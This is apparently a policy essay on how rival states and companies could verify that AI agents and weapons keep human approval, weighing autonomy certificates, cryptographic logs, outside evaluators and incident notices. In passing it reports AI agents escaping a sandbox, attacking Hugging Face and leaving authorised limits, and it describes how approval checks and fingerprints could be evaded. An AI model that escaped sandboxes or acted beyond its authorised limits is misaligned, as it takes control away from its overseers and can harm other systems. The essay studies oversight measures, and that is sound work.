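A requirement for human approval of drone strikes is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos. Satellites can photograph silos, and building more takes months of digging. Human approval depends on a setting in the drone's software, which an engineer can change within minutes. The drone looks the same from outside after the change, and it still needs the same radio link because a drone that attacks without approval also sends pictures home.

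Inspectors would have to check while human approval was switched off to catch the change. Suppose a state requires approval for every strike except during one six-hour attack. Six hours are 0.8% of a 30-day month, so an inspector who checked at a random moment would almost certainly find the requirement in force. The state also chooses when to attack and would be unlikely to admit inspectors that day. A monthly visit could catch a permanent change, but removing review may give an advantage that lasts only a few hours and still decides the battle.

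Another obstacle is that even an honest state may not want to prove its compliance. To show that a weapon waits for human approval, the state would have to reveal the weapon's software, and an inspector who understood the software might learn how to jam or deceive the weapon.

Several measures could give a rival part of the evidence it needs.

| Measure | What a rival could confirm | What would remain hidden |
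|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | One version of an agent stayed within its level during tests | Whether the owner still uses that version |
| Log | Nobody altered the record later | Whether the record was complete, and whether the reviewers thought about their approvals |
| Outside evaluator | How people and agents work at the places the evaluator visits | Everything at other sites |
| Incident notice | Whether the account matches the rival's own records | Incidents that never reached the rival |

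### Autonomy certificates

In their paper on levels of autonomy, Feng and colleagues propose digital certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. To get one, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at a stated level and no higher. The outside body runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes. Other developers and agents can then read the certificate in the information attached to the agent.

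If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new setting, the certificate may no longer be valid. Feng and colleagues give the example of a tool that can change a database, which creates new situations where the agent should ask for approval. The developer then has to apply again, though the outside body could review minor updates quickly. This is the right rule for safety, but developers update their agents often, and every renewal takes time that a rival without certificates would save.

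Tests alone can't prove that an agent always asks for approval. An agent that skips approval 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05). If it took 10,000 consequential actions a day, about 30 would go ahead without approval. The certifier would learn more by examining the harness. If the harness's code blocks any action that a person hasn't approved, the certifier can check that code as well as test the agent's behaviour. The certificate should also state that the approver is human, since Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent.

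A certificate describes the version that the developer submitted. To help others check whether that version is the one in use, the certifier could record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the harness or its settings changes. The machine running the agent would report its current fingerprint, and a rival could compare the two. But a dishonest owner could program the machine to report the old fingerprint, so the rival would need to trust the hardware. That might be possible for companies that share a data centre provider, but probably not for opposing armies.

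Choosing a certifier is also difficult. Feng and colleagues suggest government agencies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profit organisations such as METR, or commercial firms. These could work for American and European companies, but China would have little reason to trust a certifier from the United States or one of its allies, and the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese one. A joint body could start by testing civilian agents, which involve less sensitive secrets.

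### Logs and outside evaluators

A log of approvals would let an investigator reconstruct who allowed an action and what they saw. A state won't share its military logs with a rival in real time, but it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log and keep the log itself secret. If a dispute arose months later, the state could show the relevant pages to an arbitrator, who would check them against the fingerprint to confirm that they hadn't been changed. This check wouldn't reveal whether the state had left things out on the day, or whether the people recorded as approving actions had clicked through hundreds of requests without reading them.

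Outside evaluators can find problems that a document wouldn't reveal, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring. An evaluator who stays for months can see whether staff use the approval gate or find ways around it, and can plant errors to test the reviewers. A public report from such an evaluator would give a rival company better evidence than the company's promise. The evidence would be stronger still if the evaluator could arrive without warning and publish without the company's permission.

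China's preference for outside testing over permanent monitors makes a shared system of evaluators harder to set up, but some testing is already done across borders. Reuters reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, so foreigners can test it without asking the company.

Open weights let outsiders test what a model can do but reveal very little about what it is permitted to do, because anyone who downloads the model chooses its harness, tools and approval settings. A foreign tester can find out that a Chinese model is able to break out of a sandbox, but not whether a Chinese ministry lets it run unattended. The freedom to choose these settings also weakens China's rule that users keep the final decision, because a developer can't enforce a human approval requirement on a copy that someone else controls.

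### Incident notices

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without inspectors and without either side revealing its software. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing might have spent the five days before OpenAI's admission preparing to retaliate against the American government. Through the channel, Beijing could learn within a few hours which company ran the agents, what they had been told to do and whether anyone had stopped them.

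For this to work, the two governments have to agree on which incidents to report. A workable definition might cover any case where an agent leaves its authorised limits and reaches a system in the other country, or where a weapon attacks without the approval its rules require. The governments would also need a reporting deadline and a contact who can be reached at any hour. Companies would have to report incidents to their own governments quickly, which voluntary reporting does not guarantee.

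A state could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or say nothing and hope that the victim, like many in 2026, doesn't notice. However, when an agent gets into a rival's network, the rival has its own logs and can check whether the notice matches them on the times, the targets and how the agent stopped. A government that had received several accurate notices, including some about intrusions it had missed, would have reason to believe the next one.
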